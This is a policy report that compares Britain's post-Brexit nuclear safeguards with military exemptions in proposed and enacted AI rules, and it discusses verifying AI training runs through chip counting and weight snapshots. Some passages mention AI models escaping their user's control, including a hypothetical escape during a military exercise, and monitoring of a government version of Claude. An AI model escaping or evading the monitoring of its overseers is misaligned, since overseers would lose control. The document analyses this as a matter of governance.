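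There is little sign that anyone wanted to leave Euratom to escape inspection. EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, told MPs that it saw no particular benefit in leaving. The advantages listed in a parliamentary committee's report, such as freedom from the treaty's rules on reviewing investment in new plants, concerned business. From January 2018 the government sought a close association with Euratom while preparing to run its own system.

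### A British inspectorate

Until then, the Commission had kept the accounts of British civil nuclear material and passed them to the IAEA. Britain needed a law, inspectors and a computer system to take over this work.

The Nuclear Safeguards Act became law in June 2018. According to the UK government's *UK nuclear safeguards on track for EU exit*, it gave a new safeguards role to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security, and let ministers set the details by regulation. The Act's stated aim is to ensure that nuclear material, plants and equipment "are only available for use for civil activities". The regulations under the Act allow operators to take material out of civil use with permission, so the Act differs less from the Euratom Treaty than this stricter-sounding aim suggests. Under the treaty, inspectors check whether material goes to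 its declared use.

Britain's 2019 safeguards regulations kept most of Euratom's procedures, including monthly reports and yearly inventories. Operators also write an accountancy and control plan setting out how they track their material. The Office for Nuclear Regulation inspects the operators, sends their accounts to the IAEA and reports to ministers once a year.

In its 2018 consultation on the draft regulations, the UK government promised a safeguards system similar to the existing one. The system would meet Britain's international obligations, which are lighter than Euratom's rules, from the first day and build on them over time. The November 2018 draft of the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU, as quoted by Sudakovova, set a higher standard by requiring a system "offering equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's.

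Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain also took ownership of Euratom's safeguards equipment in the country at the end of the transition period, and paid for it. Formal ownership of civil plutonium and enriched uranium in Britain passed from Euratom to the companies and public bodies that already had the right to use the material.

The energy department paid for ONR's preparations, and in spring 2018 the government advanced a further £4.63 million of the cost from its contingencies fund. ONR recruited and trained new inspectors, and in May 2018 it awarded a contract for a computer system to process operators' reports. It planned to run this system alongside Euratom's for a few months before relying on it. Operators now pay ONR fees for its safeguards work.

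### The new agreement with the IAEA

Britain and the IAEA signed a new voluntary offer agreement, INFCIRC/951, on 7 June 2018. It took effect, together with a new additional protocol, at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, when Euratom safeguards ended. The text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024).

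Under Article 1 of the new agreement, Britain accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in facilities or parts thereof" on its territory, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". These terms are the same as in the 1978 agreement, except that Euratom is no longer a party. The rules for listing, removing and selecting plants are also unchanged.

Britain also has some control over how the IAEA inspects. It can object to individual inspectors, and it can insist that inspectors study sensitive plant designs on British premises, without taking copies to Vienna. If it decides that unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, it must work out with the agency how inspectors can still do their job, and the director general reports the arrangement to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

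The Board's powers are narrower than those the Commission had. If inspectors cannot verify that material in a plant they have selected is still in civil use, the Board may call on Britain to put this right. If Britain fails to do so within a reasonable time, the Board can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where Britain has a veto. The Board does not have these powers over listed plants that the IAEA has not selected. An arbitral tribunal can give binding decisions in most other disputes, but it cannot review the Board's findings on verification.

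The agreement lasts as long as Britain belongs to the NPT, but either side can end it on six months' notice if it concludes, after consulting the other, that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

### Taking material out today

*The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) now require an operator to notify ONR at least 14 days before removing material from civil activities and to have ONR's written consent. Article 14 of INFCIRC/951 also requires the government to give the IAEA advance notice of any withdrawal for national security reasons. The article sets no minimum notice period, and the IAEA has no right to refuse.

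The need for consent stops a company from sending material to a defence site on its own initiative, but it is a weaker check on the government. The regulation lists no grounds on which ONR may refuse, and a British regulator would find it hard to overrule ministers on what national security requires. Britain had to notify two foreign inspectorates before the exit and now notifies only one.

So far this has made no visible difference. The 1998 policy against withdrawals for weapons is still in place, and the yearly statements still show only minor uses. One entry in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Withdrawals for 2024 (from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2024)* covers less than 18 milligrams of plutonium and uranium.

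The 2019 regulations are simpler than Euratom's for plants that do both civil and defence work. They do not apply to anything done for defence purposes, but do apply to civil material in a plant that is only partly civil. They have no equivalent of Euratom's intermediate class of material "liable to be assigned" to defence. The changes the government announced for 2026 did not alter the defence exemption or the coverage of civil material in partly civil plants.

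### New terms with suppliers

Britain mines no uranium. Foreign suppliers had sold to it under Euratom's agreements, which would no longer cover Britain after it left. The government gave priority to new or updated agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and by late March 2018 its officials had held more than 50 meetings or calls with the four governments. It finished the American agreement first, on 4 May 2018, because ratification takes longest in the United States. The Australian agreement followed on 21 August. All four are now in operation, and ONR prepares regular reports for each supplier.

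The fifth agreement is with Euratom itself (Council of the European Union, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2021). It makes continued cooperation depend on "mutually satisfactory" safeguards on both sides. Material that comes to Britain under the agreement must be subject to both British and IAEA safeguards. If Britain's agreement with the IAEA lapsed, Britain would have to conclude an equivalent one without delay or, failing that, apply equivalent safeguards itself. Britain could therefore end INFCIRC/951 on six months' notice and still be obliged to the EU to ensure much the same checks on the material it had bought there.

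The ban on military use covers nuclear weapons and "any military purpose", so Britain could not use uranium supplied under the agreement as submarine fuel. The exceptions are minor, such as electricity that a military base takes from the public grid. Material that a reactor produces from the supplied uranium can also fall under the agreement, and Britain needs the EU's written consent to enrich any of it to 20% or more.

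Leaving Euratom tightened the conditions on Britain's use of European uranium. While it was a member, Britain could assign uranium from another member state to defence unless a promise of peaceful use applied to that uranium. It now has to give the EU the kind of peaceful-use promise that Canada or Australia would ask for.

Trade also involves more paperwork. While Britain was a member, Euratom's computers matched each declared shipment from a British plant to Germany with the receipt there. The same shipment is now an export. The operator must report it to ONR in advance, and Britain and Euratom then notify each other of it.

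### What ONR has found

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records 20 inspections. ONR rated 18 green, meaning it took no formal action, and two amber, meaning it asked the operator to close gaps in compliance. It also assessed eleven sets of documents, including two accountancy and control plans, both of which it rated amber. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024* had recorded 26 inspections, one of them rated amber, and ten assessments with no failings. Amber ratings therefore rose from one in 36 checks to four in 31, but the numbers are too small to show a trend. In October 2025 the chief nuclear inspector judged that the industry had maintained high standards of safeguards in the year to March, according to ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry, reports regulator* (2025).

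Most of ONR's work is desk-based. In 2025 it checked more than a thousand reports from 67 accounting areas, with about 500,000 lines of data, and sent them to the IAEA. It also regulates more than 130 small holders of nuclear material, such as universities.

The IAEA told ONR that it was satisfied with ONR's work, but it has had trouble reconciling some of the figures. The records at British plants differ from the reports the IAEA receives, because ONR has to translate accounts kept under the British regulations into the IAEA's format. In its report for 2024, ONR mentioned this problem only at Capenhurst, the enrichment site. A year later it referred to British sites in general.

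Parliament amended the regulations in July 2026, partly to bring them closer to the IAEA's. Over three years, operators will replace the plant questionnaires inherited from Euratom with the IAEA's own. The questionnaires cover design rather than accounts, so this change alone will not remove the differences in the figures. Operators must now keep their records for 30 years instead of five. The safeguards regulations no longer require them to send a special report when they find more material than expected, but ONR still wants them to report it through its general incident reporting system. The Commission's rules for EU operators still require a special report.

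The amendments also closed a gap in enforcement. ONR can write special accounting rules for an individual plant, as the Commission does, but until 2026 an operator who broke them committed no offence. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026) attributes this to an oversight. Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), a copy of the official record, shows that Earl Russell asked in the House of Lords in June 2026 why the gap had lasted seven years. The minister replied that closing it had required a statutory instrument, which does not explain the delay. The gap probably did little practical harm, since the government implies that ONR seldom needs such rules.

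### Before and after

| | Under Euratom | Since the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Main inspectorate | European Commission | ONR |
| Its inspections | About 220 in 2014 | 26 in 2024, 20 in 2025 |
| IAEA inspections | 43 in 2019 | 37 in 2024, 31 in 2025 |
| Who can punish an operator | The Commission | ONR, up to prosecution in a British court |
| Which outside body can rule against the government | The Court of Justice | An arbitral tribunal, in most disputes with the IAEA |
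| Who owns civil plutonium and enriched uranium | The Community, formally | The companies and public bodies entitled to use it |
| Who receives notice of a withdrawal | Euratom and the IAEA | ONR and the IAEA |

ONR makes about a tenth as many inspections as Euratom did, though the fall in effort may be smaller. Euratom's 220 inspections took about 1,000 person-days, or between four and five each, but ONR does not publish the length of its visits. Sellafield has also stopped reprocessing, so less plutonium is being moved. Euratom's inspectors took their own measurements and used their own cameras and seals, while ONR's mainly check whether the operator's system of accounting and control works properly. A good system makes honest mistakes less likely, but independent measurements are better at exposing an operator who falsifies its records.

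The minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the British system "was designed to be equivalent in effectiveness" to Euratom's, which describes the intention behind the system. ONR's published results show that operators mostly follow the British rules, but they do not show that ONR's inspectors would notice a missing kilogram of plutonium as soon as Euratom's would have.

Leaving Euratom weakened the independence of British safeguards more than it weakened the rules. In its 2017 factsheet, the UK government called it a fundamental principle of international safeguards that verification "is independent of the country". By that standard, regular independent verification in Britain now takes place only at the four facilities, on two sites, that the IAEA has selected. Britain carries out routine inspections itself everywhere else. The IAEA could select other plants at any time, which gives operators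 some reason to be careful, but it has made fewer inspections since Euratom left.

ONR is independent of the companies it regulates, but it is part of the British state. In August 2026 the energy department took over responsibility for sponsoring it from the work and pensions department, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The move does not change ONR's legal powers, but it puts the regulator under the department that promotes new nuclear power stations and has the strongest interest in building them quickly.

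Operators may face tougher enforcement from ONR than they did from the Commission, which could not fine or prosecute anyone. The government, however, faces weaker enforcement, because no foreign inspectorate can now order it to act, as the Commission did in 2004 over the B30 pond at Sellafield. ONR can enforce the rules against the company that runs Sellafield, but the state owns that company.

### Trade or Europe

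Trade gave Britain a strong reason to keep safeguards. In its 2018 impact assessment, the UK government called compliance vital to nuclear power's continued role in the country's energy supply. Earl Russell told the Lords in 2026 that without a credible system Britain could not trade in nuclear material, run its existing plants or attract foreign partners. The government signed agreements with the IAEA and the United States more than two years before Euratom safeguards ended, which also suggests that trade was a strong motive.

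But suppliers did not need everything that Britain kept. A supplier mainly wants to know what happens to its own material. China, for example, opens plants to the IAEA only when a supplier asks, according to Sudakovova, and its agreement with Australia requires IAEA access to plants that use Australian uranium. France's list for the IAEA is similarly limited to plants with material on which others require safeguards. Britain's list covers its civil plants in general, whether or not a supplier has asked.

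Britain kept safeguards on all its civil material partly for practical reasons. Suppliers' conditions apply to shares of a mixture, so a plant has to account for all its material to account for any one supplier's. Britain's system had also covered everything for 47 years, and sorting out which material to drop would have been work for little gain. The other reasons seem to be matters of policy. The preamble to INFCIRC/951 repeats the 1967 offer and its commercial argument. Britain has agreed to put another Sellafield store under IAEA safeguards when workers begin moving plutonium into it, so that the quantity the agency covers does not fall. The EU also made coverage equivalent to Euratom's a term of the withdrawal.

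The frequent visits by foreign inspectors, by contrast, depended on membership. No supplier required another international body to match Euratom's 220 inspections a year. The EU itself accepted inspections by Britain and any that the IAEA chose to make. Trade therefore explains why Britain still keeps full accounts and admits the IAEA, but it did not preserve the level of outside inspection Britain had accepted as a member.

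Britain kept the defence exclusion unchanged. When it left Euratom, the IAEA and the suppliers could have asked for a tighter definition of national security or a limit on withdrawals, but INFCIRC/951 contains neither. The suppliers protected themselves by attaching conditions to their own material, which they could enforce by ending supplies.

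## How AI rules and proposals already exempt military use

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and a UN resolution of August 2025 also contain military exemptions, which differ in scope. None of the three requires a state to give notice when a civil AI system is transferred to the armed forces, whereas Britain must give notice when it withdraws plutonium from safeguards.

### Exempt purposes in the EU's AI Act

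The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes safety and documentation duties on others. Article 2(3), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose rather than on who sells or uses it, so a private contractor working for an army can be exempt, and a defence ministry is not automatically exempt.

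*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the act's preamble, explains how the act treats systems that have several purposes or change from one purpose to another. The table shows how this applies to a program that recognises objects in photographs.

| Who uses the program | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Only an army | No |
| An army and a police force, both from the start | Yes, but the army's own use stays exempt |
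| A hospital at first, then an army as well | The hospital's use is covered and the army's is not |
| An army at first, then a civilian rescue service | Yes, once the rescue service uses it |

The rescue service would have to make sure the program met any requirements the act set for its new use. That could be difficult if the army had kept secret how it trained the program and which photographs it used. Euratom's inspectors had an easier task when Britain moved military plutonium into safeguards in 1998, because they could measure the plutonium without knowing its history.

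Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act does not specify who decides whether a purpose is exclusively military. The developer or user has to decide first, and a regulator who disagrees can challenge that decision, if necessary in court. Governments have a strong position in these disputes because the same paragraph preserves their powers over national security. Under Euratom's rules, by contrast, only the state can exempt material.

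The exemption also mentions only AI systems. The act places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, the large models that developers use to build chatbots and many other systems. A company that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry therefore keeps its duties for the model, even though the act does not cover the ministry's use of it.

### France and the words "national security"

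The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, left out AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The member states widened the exemption. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that their late 2022 position exempted AI for military, defence or national security purposes, as several governments wanted.

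*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes, on 18 November 2022 the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence be kept "at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France.

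The argument was mostly about surveillance. According to the reporters, the draft would have let only the military carry out surveillance in public places, and France wanted the same freedom for any authority acting for national security. In 1957 France had protected a weapons programme, but this time the military exemption was in the text from the start, and the French campaign helped extend it to police and intelligence work. Eight other governments agreed with France, so its role may not have been decisive.

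The final wording came in the last stage of talks between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission, according to the legal website Verfassungsblog. A Parliament source told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle had been one of the toughest, "and we lost it". A lawyer for the Parliament's conservative group said the article violated European law and every constitution.

Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, makes the legal case in more detail. In rulings on telephone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice distinguished between what a state does itself and what it obliges private companies to do. If a government makes companies act for it in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies, even when the aim is national security. The AI Act's exemption applies whoever carries out the activity, which is hard to reconcile with those rulings.

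Her argument is strong for a telecommunications company that has to monitor its customers, but weaker for software that an army runs on its own computers. The same Court has also ruled in the military's favour before, in the two Royal Navy cases.

Critics of the AI Act disagree about how much harm the exemption does. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expected it to have little practical effect, because an exempt practice can still break national and constitutional law. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, answered that such laws mostly work after a violation. The people affected may also be unable to complain.

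### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, commits governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 treats national security and national defence separately.

States need not apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to activities related to protecting their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes defence altogether. The European Commission (2025) links this exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

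The national security clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention is looser than the EU's. The EU exemption covers only systems "exclusively for" the exempt purposes, so a system that also has a civil purpose doesn't qualify, whereas the convention exempts activities "related to" national security, which can serve other ends too. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the clause as a blanket exemption that protects private companies as well as state agencies.

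Campaigners had tried to prevent such exemptions. ECNL (2023), a European legal group that works for civil society organisations, pointed out that human rights treaties already let states restrict certain rights for national security if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. On this view, an AI treaty could have applied to security agencies and let them justify exceptions one at a time. Euratom's rules do something similar for plants that handle civil and defence material at the same time.

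That approach needs somebody who can test the justification. Courts do this for human rights, including the European Court of Human Rights for members of the Council of Europe. The AI convention has no court of its own. Its parties hold a conference to review how it is working, and each government is the first to judge what concerns its security.

### A UN panel that may not discuss military AI

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue lasts up to two days. Neither body can conduct inspections or give orders.

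Governments strengthened the military exemption from draft to draft. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement on which the resolution was based. The third draft said that the resolution itself "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. The fourth draft, dated 17 July, also limited the activities of the panel and dialogue set up by the resolution to that domain. The final text kept this wording, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

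The drafts show that some states thought it worth excluding military AI even from a body that only writes reports, though they do not name the governments that wanted the change. A scientific report can still influence what other governments demand, and a panel that assessed military AI would have to ask for information about it.

The resolution does not define the "non-military domain" or appoint anyone to settle doubtful cases, and the panel will face many. For example, research on how well AI models find software flaws matters both to companies that repair the flaws and to armed forces that exploit them. The panel could probably describe what a publicly available model can do without covering how a particular army uses it.

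Military AI has a separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which excludes civilian AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately in Geneva. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting international rules, without deciding whether these would be binding.

| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | UN resolution |
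|---|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | Systems with an exclusively military, defence or national security purpose | Activities related to national security, and all matters of national defence | Anything in the military domain |
| Who decides | The developer or user first, then regulators and courts | Each state, at least at first | Nobody is named |
| An exempt system goes into civil use | The act applies, and the new user must ensure compliance | No special rule, but the civil activity is no longer exempt | No rule |
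| Legal force | Binding on companies and public bodies | Binding on states that ratify it | Not binding |

Under all three, the same model or program can be exempt in one use and covered in another. None of them exempts the armed forces as such, although the UN's undefined term "military domain" could come close to doing so.

### The American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills on frontier AI, the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The inspectors would be American, so exposing military secrets to a foreign state is less of a concern than it was for France in 1957. The Pentagon may still not want another department to examine its suppliers' models.

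The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped someone develop a weapon such as a biological or cyber weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

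A developer would therefore not have to plan for harm that the Pentagon lawfully caused with its model, but would still have to plan for criminal use of the same model. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework covering all their frontier models and to undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm. Winning a defence contract would not exempt a company from these duties. The exclusion applies only to the American federal government, so harm from a foreign army's use would count.

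The definition leaves some cases unclear. It covers a model that evades its user's control, and that user could be the Pentagon. If a model escaped during a lawful military exercise, the developer might argue that the risk came from federal activity, while the regulator might answer that the escape itself was not lawful activity. The definition does not specify who decides what is lawful, or whether a developer can rely on the Pentagon's word.

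Representative Lori Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November in a press release that Targeted News Service carried, with the bill's full text to follow. The July clause is good evidence of the bill's original approach to defence, but the revision may differ.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Its effect on defence would depend largely on whether supplying a model only to the Pentagon counted as a release.

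The SAFE AI Act goes further. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Unless the act made an exception, the evaluators would see a model before the Pentagon received it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, mentions national security only as something that unchecked AI threatens and does not announce an exemption for the armed forces. Hashim and colleagues do not report one in any of the three bills either. This is weak evidence that no exemption exists, because a press release or news summary could easily omit such a clause.

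One American proposal would bring defence suppliers under stricter rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that new weapons must pass safety reviews and independent tests before they reach the armed forces, but that AI faces no equivalent requirement. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk.

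The framework would have defence and intelligence agencies help set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear plants, and would place independent examiners inside AI companies. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing its own staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. Military suppliers are therefore accustomed to close inspection, provided the inspectors work for their own government.

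### Proposals for civil-only oversight

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) is the best-known proposal for international oversight of civil AI alone. It suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The organization's auditors would check whether a government regulated its AI developers to an agreed standard. Member states could then refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs.

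The model of certifying governments came from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies also assess how well governments apply common standards. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, check operators directly. Certifying governments would be less intrusive, but the organisation would depend on national regulators for most of its information about any company.

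There are several reasons to leave armed forces out of such a scheme. States that compete militarily are unlikely to show each other their most secret systems, and might all refuse to join a treaty that required it. Civil rules can also start with matters on which governments already agree, such as product safety. According to Recital 24, public international law is also a better framework than product rules for regulating the use of lethal force. But international law on armed conflict has no inspectorate for AI.

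The UN's panel and dialogue put the civil-only approach into practice in 2025, but in a much weaker form than Trager and colleagues proposed.

### Proposals that cover military AI

Other proposals of 2025 include the armed forces because they address dangers from military as well as civil use. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which a group of scientists, politicians and organisations published in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its examples include bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on letting weapons kill people without meaningful human control, neither of which a civil-only agreement could contain.

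Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty two months later. It would cap the compute anyone could use to train a model and place large groups of AI chips under monitoring. The argument for including governments is that if nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable system, it is as dangerous in a military laboratory as in a company's. Exempting the military would also give each side reason to suspect that its rival was continuing development in secret.

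Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides want to reduce different risks. Civil rules can deal with dangers from civil products, such as a flawed medical program or a chatbot that helps a criminal. But an arms race or the loss of control over a very capable model can begin inside a military programme, where those rules do not apply. Supporters of civil-only oversight can reply that a limited agreement is better than an ambitious one that the leading states reject.

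Rules could also cover how developers build large models while exempting how armed forces use them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to this, since companies still had duties for their models and the bill excluded only the risks from lawful federal activity. A similar treaty would let foreign inspectors into companies that also supply the military, which American law alone would not require.

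## Would a military exemption make civil AI oversight acceptable?

A military exemption might persuade the United States and China to let inspectors into their civil AI industries, but it might also leave those inspectors with little worth seeing. A wider exemption makes it easier for states to join but leaves less to inspect, so oversight that the leading states accept may not be useful.

### What the United States and China could gain

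The defence exemption removed a strong reason for France and Britain to refuse inspectors, but both countries also gained something by accepting them. The table compares those gains with what the United States and China might gain from inspection.

| Gain | In the nuclear case | For the United States | For China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | American uranium for France | Rare earths from China | Better American chips |
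| Markets | Membership of the Communities for Britain | AI sales in countries that demand certification | The same |
| Knowledge of a rival | French access to West German industry | China's civil training runs | American civil training runs |

Chips are the closest equivalent of the enriched uranium France wanted. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the most advanced China could buy under licence. That week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington could offer better chips to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, much as it offered nuclear fuel in 1956.

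China might not accept. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Chinese leaders may be holding out for faster chips, or they may not want to depend on a rival for chips at all. The French defence minister had the same worry about depending on American uranium in 1956. Washington would also be giving up more than it did then, because France was an ally and could not yet enrich uranium. Bessent calls the American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

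The United States would presumably forbid military use of the chips, as Canada did with its uranium, so China would have to equip its exempt data centres with Chinese chips. But each imported chip in a civil data centre could free a Chinese one for military use, just as imported uranium can free domestic uranium for weapons.

The United States has less need of Chinese supplies for AI, but it needs rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments were still working to restore shipments after a summit in September 2026. A broad trade deal could include AI inspection, just as British membership of the Communities included Euratom. But Britain expected to stay in the Communities, whereas the two leaders extended their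 trade truce by only two months. Neither government is likely to admit inspectors permanently in return for benefits that might lapse within weeks.

Other countries could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, as in the plan for an International AI Organization. This might influence American and Chinese exporters, but both have huge home markets, and their governments could retaliate.

The strongest incentive to accept oversight may be knowledge of each other's training runs, in which developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Each government has reason to worry about what the other's companies are about to build. The United States and China have begun a dialogue in which they expect to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).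 They have also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. Inspectors could check whether what each side tells the other is true.

France got a better deal from the defence exemption than the United States or China could expect from a military AI exemption, because West Germany had no exempt sector of its own. If both the United States and China had an exemption, each would see only the other's civil AI.

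Governments might also open some civil sites to inspection to encourage other countries to accept limits, as the United States and Britain offered to do in 1967. Such an offer can impose little burden, since the IAEA inspects very few of the nuclear plants made available to it.

#### The objection that an exemption would not remove

President Trump agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. His objection concerned AI competition as a whole, so a military exemption would not address it. Much of the American lead belongs to companies that sell to the public, and their training methods and model weights are on the civil side, where inspectors would work.

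The closer precedent is West Germany's fear in 1956 that France would use inspections to study German technology. An AI agreement would need limits on access like Euratom's, but those limits would have to work between rivals rather than allies.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two leaders therefore reached an understanding on military AI before any agreement to inspect civil AI. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". It was also easy to reach, because neither country has to show the other how its forces make decisions. Governments seem more willing to discuss military AI than to let anyone inspect AI of either kind.

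### Counting chips instead of plutonium

The chips used for AI are tangible, although critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that AI itself is intangible software, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium powder, because each chip is a separate object, while powder can get stuck in pipes. An inspector who finds 89,990 chips where the records list 90,000 knows that ten are missing.

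An inspector learns less from counting chips than from checking plutonium. If 8 kg of plutonium has stayed in a sealed container, nobody has made a bomb from it, but a chip can stay in its rack all year and help to train several models, some for a customer in another country. From the number of chips, an inspector can estimate the most computing anyone could have done, but not what they computed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas nothing equivalent exists for what an AI model can do.

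One response is to check for something easier to detect than danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that an agreement should ideally ban dangerous AI, but that people do not yet understand the dangers well enough for this to work. It therefore suggests that inspectors look for large training runs. They would exclude equipment that could never support one, such as a personal computer, and check that nobody was using the remaining chips for one.

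Euratom also concentrates on large holders, using effective kilograms. Its thresholds are based on the fixed physics of uranium and plutonium, whereas the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as developers find better methods. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. If better methods halved the requirement every year, after three years a run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more companies each time.

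### Research on checking what chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification and describes them as largely independent. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. If a government defeats one layer, another may still catch it. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

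In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, an American researcher, proposed one technical method for verifying AI training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company used 5% of 90,000 civil chips for an undeclared run, inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that had taken part. If the run used only 0.5% of the chips, the chance would be 26%, but those 450 chips would need more than 17 years to reach 10^26 operations at the speed used in the example below. Large runs need many chips at once, so they are easier to find than a slow theft of plutonium.

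This calculation assumes that the chosen chips hold genuine snapshots from the right dates. A government with physical control of a chip might be able to alter its software or replace its records. Inspectors would also need to be sure the records were complete without copying the weights, which would make the inspectors a security risk.

Simpler methods could help in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. But that would mean more foreign inspectors inside the buildings, which the leading states might refuse.

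None of this works on undeclared chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide because it would draw well over 100 megawatts of electricity. A group of exempt chips inside a declared civil data centre would be much harder to identify from outside.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says an agreement would also have to settle what inspectors certify, what triggers closer scrutiny and how the response escalates. Following Euratom's model, an AI inspectorate could certify that civil chips had run the declared programs and investigate chips with missing records. It might be able to withhold new chips as a penalty, but only in countries that import them.

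### One model for civil and military users

The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it would be to apply Euratom's test of declared use to a model with many uses.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used versions called Claude Gov, made for national security customers. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but the monitoring in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

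Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If the developer cannot see what a military customer does, an outside inspector who visits the developer will not find out either.

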